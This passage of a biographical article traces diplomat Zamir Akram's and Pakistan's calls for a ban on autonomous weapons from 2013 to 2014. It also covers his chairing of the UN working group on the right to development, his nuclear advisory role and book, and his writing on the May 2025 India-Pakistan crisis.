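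The resolution also called for a panel of experts, which met on 22 September 2014. Its members included Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Shahzad Akbar, a Pakistani lawyer who represented families of people killed in strikes. Heyns had written in 2013 that existing law was adequate for drones if states followed it, but he was much less confident about weapons that no human controls.

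### The debate of 30 May 2013

Special rapporteurs are independent experts who report to the Council. In a report published in April 2013, Heyns asked whether it was inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. He recommended that each state adopt a moratorium on autonomous weapons, be open about how it reviews new weapons, and work with a high-level panel on the subject.

The Council took up the report on 30 May, in the first debate on autonomous weapons in any multilateral forum. Akram headed Pakistan's mission but did not speak. Mariam Aftab delivered one statement for the OIC and another for Pakistan. For the OIC, she asked Heyns whether national moratoriums would be enough or whether states should start working towards a ban, but she did not call for one. For Pakistan, she went further, saying states should "move beyond national moratoria" and "consider a ban on the use", rather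 than the development, of the weapons.

Aftab first argued from fairness, saying that when one side risks only money and not its soldiers, the result "is no longer war but one-sided killing". This is a strong moral objection but a poor test for banning a weapon, because it applies equally to cruise missiles and high-altitude bombing, and the laws of war have never required an attacker to run risks.

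Aftab's next argument, that cheaper wars would be more frequent, is stronger because it would hold even if the machines never hit the wrong target. She expected developing countries to suffer most, as they had in wars since the end of the Cold War. Wareham notes that when Aftab spoke, she left out a phrase from her written text about developing countries "who may not have access to this technology". The phrase suggests that Pakistan was also worried about falling behind.

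Pakistan's experience with drones shaped the rest of the argument. Aftab agreed with Heyns that autonomous weapons take the problems of drones to their extreme. She said drones had shown that once states are using a technology, it is "almost impossible to restrict their use", so restrictions should come as early as possible. She cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as a precedent. States agreed to it before any army had used such lasers in war.

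The precedent shows that an early ban is possible, but lasers were a much easier case. The protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and some weapons were already highly autonomous. The American delegate told the Council that the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, which can fire without a human command while people supervise them, met the report's basic definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States had operated such systems for decades.

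Britain gave the clearest reply to Pakistan. Its delegate said existing international law was sufficient and that Britain had "no plans to call for or to support an international ban". He also challenged the link with drones, arguing that a human selects the target of a drone strike. The distinction is fair, but it does not answer Aftab's point that weapons are hard to restrict once they have been introduced.

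The European Union and the United States wanted to move the discussion of autonomous weapons out of the Human Rights Council. The EU preferred the UN's arms control forums, and the United States wanted a forum that focused on humanitarian law and included the states developing the technology. France and Brazil suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which had military and technical expertise that the Council lacked. But the CCW made decisions by consensus, so the countries most interested in the weapons could block a ban there. In the Council, Pakistan could win a vote, as it did on drones ten months later.

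By October Pakistan was naming the CCW as a suitable forum, as were Britain and the United States, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013). In November the CCW's members agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts in May 2014.

### What Akram asked for

Pakistan's requests changed several times over the next year and a half, and Akram made only some of them.

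| Date | Forum | Speaker | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2013 | Human Rights Council | Mariam Aftab | Consider a ban on use |
| 16 October 2013 | First Committee | Zamir Akram | International regulation of development and use |
| 29 October 2013 | First Committee | Khalil Hashmi | International limits on production |
| May 2014 | CCW | Not named | Pre-emptive ban through a new protocol |
| 15 October 2014 | First Committee | Zamir Akram | Rules to ensure lawful use |
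| 22 October 2014 | First Committee | Zamir Akram | Pre-emptive ban on further development and use |

Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013) names the speakers for October 2013 and lists Hashmi as a counsellor. Pakistan's speakers at the CCW meetings are harder to identify. Pakistan spoke there in November 2013, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2013 Meeting of States Parties* (2013), but the list does not name its representative. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) summarises Pakistan's statement of May 2014 without naming the speaker. It is also unclear who spoke for Pakistan at the second experts' meeting in April 2015. Akram may have delivered any of these statements as head of the mission, but junior colleagues often spoke for it.

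The Pakistan Mission to United Nations (2014) confirms in its archive that Akram gave both October 2014 speeches. On 15 October he asked for rules to ensure that states used armed drones and autonomous weapons only in accordance with the UN Charter, human rights law and humanitarian law. Dawn quoted him as saying, "Technology must follow the law and not the other way around." His request for rules assumes that some lawful use is possible.

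On 22 October, Akram told the committee that autonomous weapons were "by nature unethical" because machines lack compassion and intuition. He said they would make war easier to start and create an "accountability vacuum", since nobody could say who was responsible for the harm they did. He called on states to ban their further development and use pre-emptively, and on those developing them to stop producing and using them at once. The full passage is in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014).

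Pakistan is unlikely to have changed its policy in that week, since it had already asked for a pre-emptive ban in May. The mission was probably reusing two older texts that were not quite consistent. The passage of 15 October repeats parts of Akram's 2013 speech almost word for word, while the one of 22 October follows Pakistan's CCW statement from May, including the phrase "accountability vacuum". Akram's call for a ban was therefore his government's existing position, though he was the first Pakistani recorded by name as making that call in full.

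In May, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had challenged Akram's claim that the weapons are unethical by nature. He told the CCW meeting that well-designed robots could behave more ethically than human soldiers and so save civilian lives. Spain's delegate observed that a robot would feel no anger, hatred or panic, but also no pity. If Arkin is right, Akram's point about compassion is not enough to justify a permanent ban, but Akram's arguments about responsibility and war becoming easier would still stand. Arkin thought a ban premature but supported a moratorium until states had agreed on what they were regulating.

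Akram's description of the weapons also caused difficulties. He spoke of states "currently developing and using" them, although most delegations had said in May that the weapons did not yet exist. On 15 October he had described them as weapons that fire on "pre-programmed targets" without human intervention. A ban using that definition might well cover missile defences that the United States already had, which would make American agreement very unlikely.

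In the same 22 October speech, Akram said the CCW was the ideal place to deal with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, because it balanced humanitarian concerns with states' security needs. By then more than a hundred countries had signed a separate treaty banning cluster munitions outright, but Pakistan, which had such weapons, had not. Akram was more willing to ban a weapon that other countries were developing than one that Pakistan already owned. The same could be said of many governments, and it does not make his case against autonomous weapons wrong.

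### Was Pakistan the first country to call for a ban?

Pakistan was probably the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, if a request to consider a ban counts as a call for one. Wareham treats it as one, and names Pakistan as the only state that expressed support for a ban on 30 May 2013. Sierra Leone and Cuba backed a moratorium that day. Governments had never debated the subject in a multilateral forum before, so an earlier call is unlikely.

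If only an explicit call for a ban counts, it is less clear that Pakistan was first. In October 2013 Pakistan asked for regulation, while Costa Rica proposed that states discuss an eventual prohibition. When the CCW's experts met on 13 May 2014, Ecuador spoke first in the general exchange of views and asked for a protocol prohibiting the design and use of autonomous weapons. Pakistan asked for a pre-emptive ban two speakers later. Egypt and the Holy See called for a ban in the same session, and Cuba did so before the meeting ended.

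Akram spoke even later, after Ecuador had called for a pre-emptive ban in the First Committee on 9 October 2014. Cuba asked for a binding prohibition on the same day as Akram. Most other countries wanted only to continue discussions. India shared some of Akram's concerns and warned against encouraging force "just because it affords the prospects of lesser casualties to one side", but did not ask for a ban.

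### Later talks in the CCW

The CCW held further expert meetings, and in December 2016 its members set up a formal group of governmental experts. Akram's successor in Geneva, Tehmina Janjua, presided over the conference that made the decision.

Pakistan has since moved towards a mixture of bans and rules. In a working paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2023), it proposed a legal instrument with "prohibitions and regulations" on the development, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. It noted that the CCW's existing protocols already ban some weapons and restrict others. The proposal is less sweeping than Akram's demand in 2014, and easier to reconcile with weapons that have only some autonomous functions.

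Pakistan has also linked autonomous weapons to its older concern with nuclear deterrence. In 2025, at the General Assembly's 80th session, it told the First Committee that weapons using AI without meaningful human control would increase nuclear risks by leaving less time for decisions.

The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) that governments meeting in Geneva had agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. According to the same report, the United States proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

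## Working-group chair, nuclear adviser and author since 2015

In 2015, just as his time as ambassador was ending, the Human Rights Council's Working Group on the Right to Development elected Akram Chair-Rapporteur, to run its meetings and report on its work. He still held the post, his longest-running, in 2026. During the same period he advised the Strategic Plans Division, published a book on Pakistan's nuclear diplomacy and wrote about the May 2025 fighting with India.

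### The right to development

In 1986, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration that development is a human right. Akram's later draft treaty gives this right both to individuals and to whole peoples, who are entitled to take part in development and to share in its benefits. The draft treats development broadly, so that it covers political life, culture and the environment as well as the economy.

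Governments disagree about who has duties under the right to development, and to whom. At the group's 2016 session, the United States wanted a definition limited to rights "that each individual may demand from his or her own Government", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Right to Development* (2016). Developing countries also wanted duties between states. South Africa, speaking for the African countries, raised trade, market access and technology transfer. Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, wanted to move towards a binding treaty.

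The working group on the right to development dates from 1998 and is open to every UN member. In 2015 its members could not at first agree on a chair, so they opened their session on 27 April and suspended it at the first meeting until they had a consensus candidate (UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Working Group on the Right to Development* (2015)). By September Akram was presenting the group's report to the Council. He argued that the right to development must be central to the UN's new development goals for 2030 (UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council begins general debate* (2015)).

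The group asked him to draft standards for putting the right into practice, and he had a draft ready when it re-elected him without a vote in April 2016. India, his usual opponent in Geneva, called his proposed standards a good starting point. India and Pakistan had also voted the same way in 2015, when the Council passed a resolution on the right by 33 votes to 10, with 4 abstentions. France, Germany and Estonia were among those that voted against it (UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council adopts two resolutions* (2015)). Akram's support came mainly from developing countries. In May 2024 Uganda nominated him for the chair on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement (Uganda's Mission in Geneva's *25th Session of the Inter-Working Group on the Right to Development* (2024)).

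### The draft covenant

In 2018 the Council voted by a majority to develop a binding treaty, according to IISD's *Intergovernmental Working Group continues work to develop a draft Convention*, and asked Akram to produce the text. He chose five specialists in international law on the advice of the UN human rights office. One of them, Mihir Kanade of India, wrote the first draft after the office sent a questionnaire to governments, UN agencies, campaign groups and academics. Ten outside experts commented on the draft. Akram approved the result, which came out in January 2020. Governments discussed successive revisions until 2023.

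The experts disagreed about what to call the treaty, and at the end Akram himself decided to change its name from "convention" to "covenant". Akram (2023) acknowledged in *Draft international covenant on the right to development* that the two words have the same legal force. But the new name would put the treaty beside the two 1966 covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights.

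The draft has 39 articles and no numerical targets. Kanade told a UN expert meeting in 2026 that states would have duties at three levels: towards people at home, towards people abroad whom their national policies affect, and when they act together in bodies such as the World Bank. His examples of harmful national policies were unilateral sanctions and tariffs that break world trade rules. He said the draft created no new obligations, but a government that has never accepted that its tariffs can violate foreigners' human rights would probably disagree.

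Akram sent a video message to the same meeting, which the United Nations transcribed. He complained that a group of states had made only general statements about the draft, and that the European Union had sent written comments only in the final round. He attributed this to their "fundamental opposition to the very concept" of a binding treaty, which fits what the Americans and Europeans had said. Kanade's account of the drafting suggests a further reason. He said the experts' rule was to accept suggestions that strengthened the draft and reject those that weakened it. A government that wanted a weaker treaty, or none, therefore had little to gain by proposing amendments.

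The Council sent the draft to the General Assembly in autumn 2023. Pakistan's Mission to the UN in Geneva supported the move because every UN member has a seat in the Assembly. In his July 2023 report, Akram had recommended that the Assembly convene a conference to consider the draft and conclude a treaty. By 2026 he was warning that negotiations in the Assembly could dilute or derail the draft, and he suggested that states adopt it for the declaration's fortieth anniversary that year. He called consensus desirable but was ready to go ahead without it. This differed from his approach at the Conference on Disarmament, which he had held up using the consensus rule, although the Assembly decides by vote.

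The EU's position had changed little by the group's May 2026 session. It considered existing human rights treaties sufficient and argued that a new one could not be effective without broad support (EEAS's *Intergovernmental Working Group on the Right to Development* (2026)). This is somewhat circular, since the EU's own reluctance is one reason support is limited. But the practical point is right, because a treaty binds only the states that join it. If rich countries stay out, its duties on trade and finance will fall mostly on the countries that asked for them.

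In 2017 the State of Palestine gave Akram its Star of Merit for his support as OIC coordinator, according to APLN. A book review in Defence Journal dates the award to 2007, before he held that role.

### Adviser to the Strategic Plans Division

By 2023, Akram was advising the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. A reviewer of his book described him that year as a current adviser, but it is unclear when he began. He still had the title when he spoke at a discussion of the American missile sanctions of December 2024, according to The News' *Missile sanctions*. An author's note from 2025 instead describes him as an adviser at the Institute of Strategic Studies Islamabad (ISSI), a think tank. He may have left the Division by then or held both positions.

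The role makes him a better guide to official thinking than most commentators, but it gives him little freedom to criticise the policy in public. His writing is good evidence of how Pakistan's nuclear establishment justifies its decisions, but his claims about India's motives, or about who won a battle, need support from other sources.

### *The Security Imperative*

Paramount Books in Karachi published Akram's book in 2023. ISSI held the launch on 22 March, and Maleeha Lodhi's review appeared in Dawn five days later. Noor, reviewing it for Modern Diplomacy, dates it to 2019, which must be wrong because the book covers events up to 2020.

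Akram drew on declassified documents, interviews with people involved and his 38 years in the foreign service. He argues that Pakistan sought nuclear weapons out of fear of India, not for prestige. Pakistan had first relied on military alliances, but these did not prevent its defeat by India in 1971. India's nuclear test in 1974 then convinced Pakistan's leaders that they needed their own deterrent.

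He also argues that the West punished Pakistan for India's 1974 nuclear test. After the test, the US Congress passed the Symington, Glenn and Solarz amendments, which Akram considers an attempt to stop Pakistan's programme. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with Pakistan under American pressure, and France later dropped the sale of a reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from spent fuel. Pakistan continued its programme in secret. Akram also describes Pakistan's proposals for regional arms control in the 1990s and the sanctions talks he took part in during that decade. He regards the 2005 nuclear agreement between the United States and India as "nuclear exceptionalism" in India's favour.

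The 2005 deal is his best evidence, since the United States offered India civil nuclear trade that it did not offer Pakistan. The earlier record is more mixed. Washington held back its pressure on Pakistan during the Afghan war, and in 1998 it imposed sanctions on both countries for their nuclear tests.

Akram also defends full spectrum deterrence, Pakistan's policy, announced in 2011, of having nuclear options against every level of attack, from a short incursion to all-out war. The policy is largely a response to India's Cold Start doctrine. If Pakistan had only large weapons aimed at cities, India might doubt that Pakistan would risk its own destruction by using them over a few captured border towns. Small battlefield weapons make the threat easier to believe, but they also make nuclear war more likely, as Akram admitted in 2011.

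The book also covers Pakistan's older doctrine, which the country calls "credible minimum deterrence". The two doctrines are hard to reconcile, because deterring more kinds of attack takes more kinds of weapon. Akram's argument at the launch also leaves "minimum" with little meaning. He said that deterrence changes with technology and policy, so Pakistan must keep developing its forces, Associated Press of Pakistan reported.

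The book is most self-critical about Pakistan's internal problems. According to Lodhi, Akram concludes that nuclear weapons cannot solve these problems and that the problems can weaken deterrence. At a talk in Karachi, he similarly said that a country's foreign policy depends on its situation at home, including its economy (The News' *Ex-envoy calls for comprehensive strategy to boost cooperation with friendly nations*).

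### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the book, and most had some connection to its author or to Pakistan's security institutions. Lodhi, who had been Akram's ambassador in Washington, praised its "sharp insight and extraordinary breadth". One speaker at the launch, Major General Ausaf Ali, was an adviser to the Strategic Plans Division. Another, the former Joint Chiefs chairman General Zubair Mahmood Hayat, commended Akram for presenting Pakistan's narrative effectively. Iqbal (2023), of the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad, also wrote favourably about the book and agreed with its argument that Pakistan acted out of insecurity.

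The sharpest criticism came from Meer (2023), an intern at a think tank in Quetta, writing in a journal of Pakistan's National Defence University. He recommended the book but found the opening chapter descriptive and the closing proposals vague. He also objected that Akram explained India's nuclear programme almost entirely as a search for status and neglected India's security concerns. *Clearing Nuclear Fears*, an otherwise admiring review in SouthAsia, also called for more on Indian policy.

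This is a serious gap, because Akram's thesis depends on a contrast between a frightened Pakistan and an ambitious India. India lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon two years later. If fear justifies Pakistan's bomb, Akram needs to explain why it does not help to justify India's.

Noor wanted more on what Pakistan's arsenal means for regional stability and on how other countries responded. Her review has errors besides the publication date, such as putting India's first nuclear test in the same year as the 1971 war.

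### Missiles and the May 2025 fighting

In December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on Pakistani entities that it accused of developing long-range missiles. Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, warned that Pakistan would eventually be able to hit the United States. Akram replied in an article for ISSI, *American Sanctions on Pakistan's Missile Programme*, that the charge was absurd because Pakistan's programme was aimed only at India. He traced the missiles partly to earlier American policy, since Washington had withheld F-16s that Pakistan could have used to deliver nuclear weapons. Without the aircraft, Pakistan needed missiles, especially after India deployed its own near the border in 1997.

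This is a plausible account of how the programme began, but it doesn't answer Finer, who was talking about the missiles' capabilities as well as Pakistan's intentions. Akram made his case harder to defend in 2025, when he wrote that Pakistan could already reach every target on the Indian mainland and islands. India might still be a reason to build better missiles, but hardly ones with a longer range.

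He made that remark in an article on the May 2025 fighting for a special issue of ISSRA's *E9 Quarterly* (2025), a National Defence University periodical. The crisis began on 22 April, when gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and, on the night of 6–7 May, attacked what it called terrorist infrastructure there. The two countries struck each other's air bases before a ceasefire on 10 May.

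Akram suggests that the Pahalgam attack was a "false-flag" operation, staged to discredit Pakistan and help India's government in state elections. He offers thin evidence: India accused Pakistan within hours and turned down a neutral inquiry, and Pahalgam is more than 200 km from the Line of Control. The quick accusation suggests that India was ready to blame Pakistan, but not that it organised the killings, and the distance makes infiltration harder but not impossible.

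Akram writes that Pakistan shot down six Indian aircraft and that this, together with its other conventional strikes, forced the ceasefire. India's chief of defence staff admitted that India lost aircraft but rejected that number. Akram also contrasts India's use of the BrahMos, a cruise missile that he calls ballistic, with Pakistan's decision not to use its longer-range ballistic missiles, which are meant for nuclear warheads.

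In his main argument, Akram answers Indian commentators who had said that India's strikes exposed full spectrum deterrence as a bluff. He says that Pakistan's conventional forces were enough, so it never threatened to use nuclear weapons, but that its nuclear weapons are the reason India did not launch a ground offensive. Both claims can be true, but he goes too far when he adds that Pakistan's deterrent has kept India from starting "even a limited conventional or nuclear war against Pakistan", since his article describes four days of limited war. The events better fit M. A. Gul's conclusion, in the same issue, that India has widened the room for conventional strikes despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

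Akram is more persuasive about the danger ahead. "The next crisis will begin from where the last ended," he writes, and he warns that it could cross the nuclear threshold by accident, perhaps without American mediation to stop it. He blames India for this risk and wants Pakistan to prepare for another attack. He does not repeat his 2011 call for better hotlines or discuss military AI in the article, though another contributor, Rabia Akhtar, covers deepfakes and AI-generated propaganda.

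In September 2025 ISSI launched Akram's longer paper, *Commentary on Western Assessments of the Pakistan-India Crisis of May 2025*. He examined the work of four British and American experts on terrorism, the military engagements, restraint and India's declared "new normal" of retaliating for attacks. According to the abstract, he found a clear bias towards India and blamed "Group Think" arising from the West's alliance with it. Four experts are a small sample for judging Western analysts in general. Akram accepts that Pakistani and Indian analyses, presumably including his own, are likely to be partisan.

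At the launch, he said that Pakistani scholars struggle to publish in the West and that those who succeed often take a pro-Western line. He thought these scholars arguably did more harm than Western analysts. He proposed that Pakistani universities and think tanks publish together at home instead, the Associated Press of Pakistan reported. That would get more Pakistani work into print but do little to reach the Western readers whose views he wants to change.
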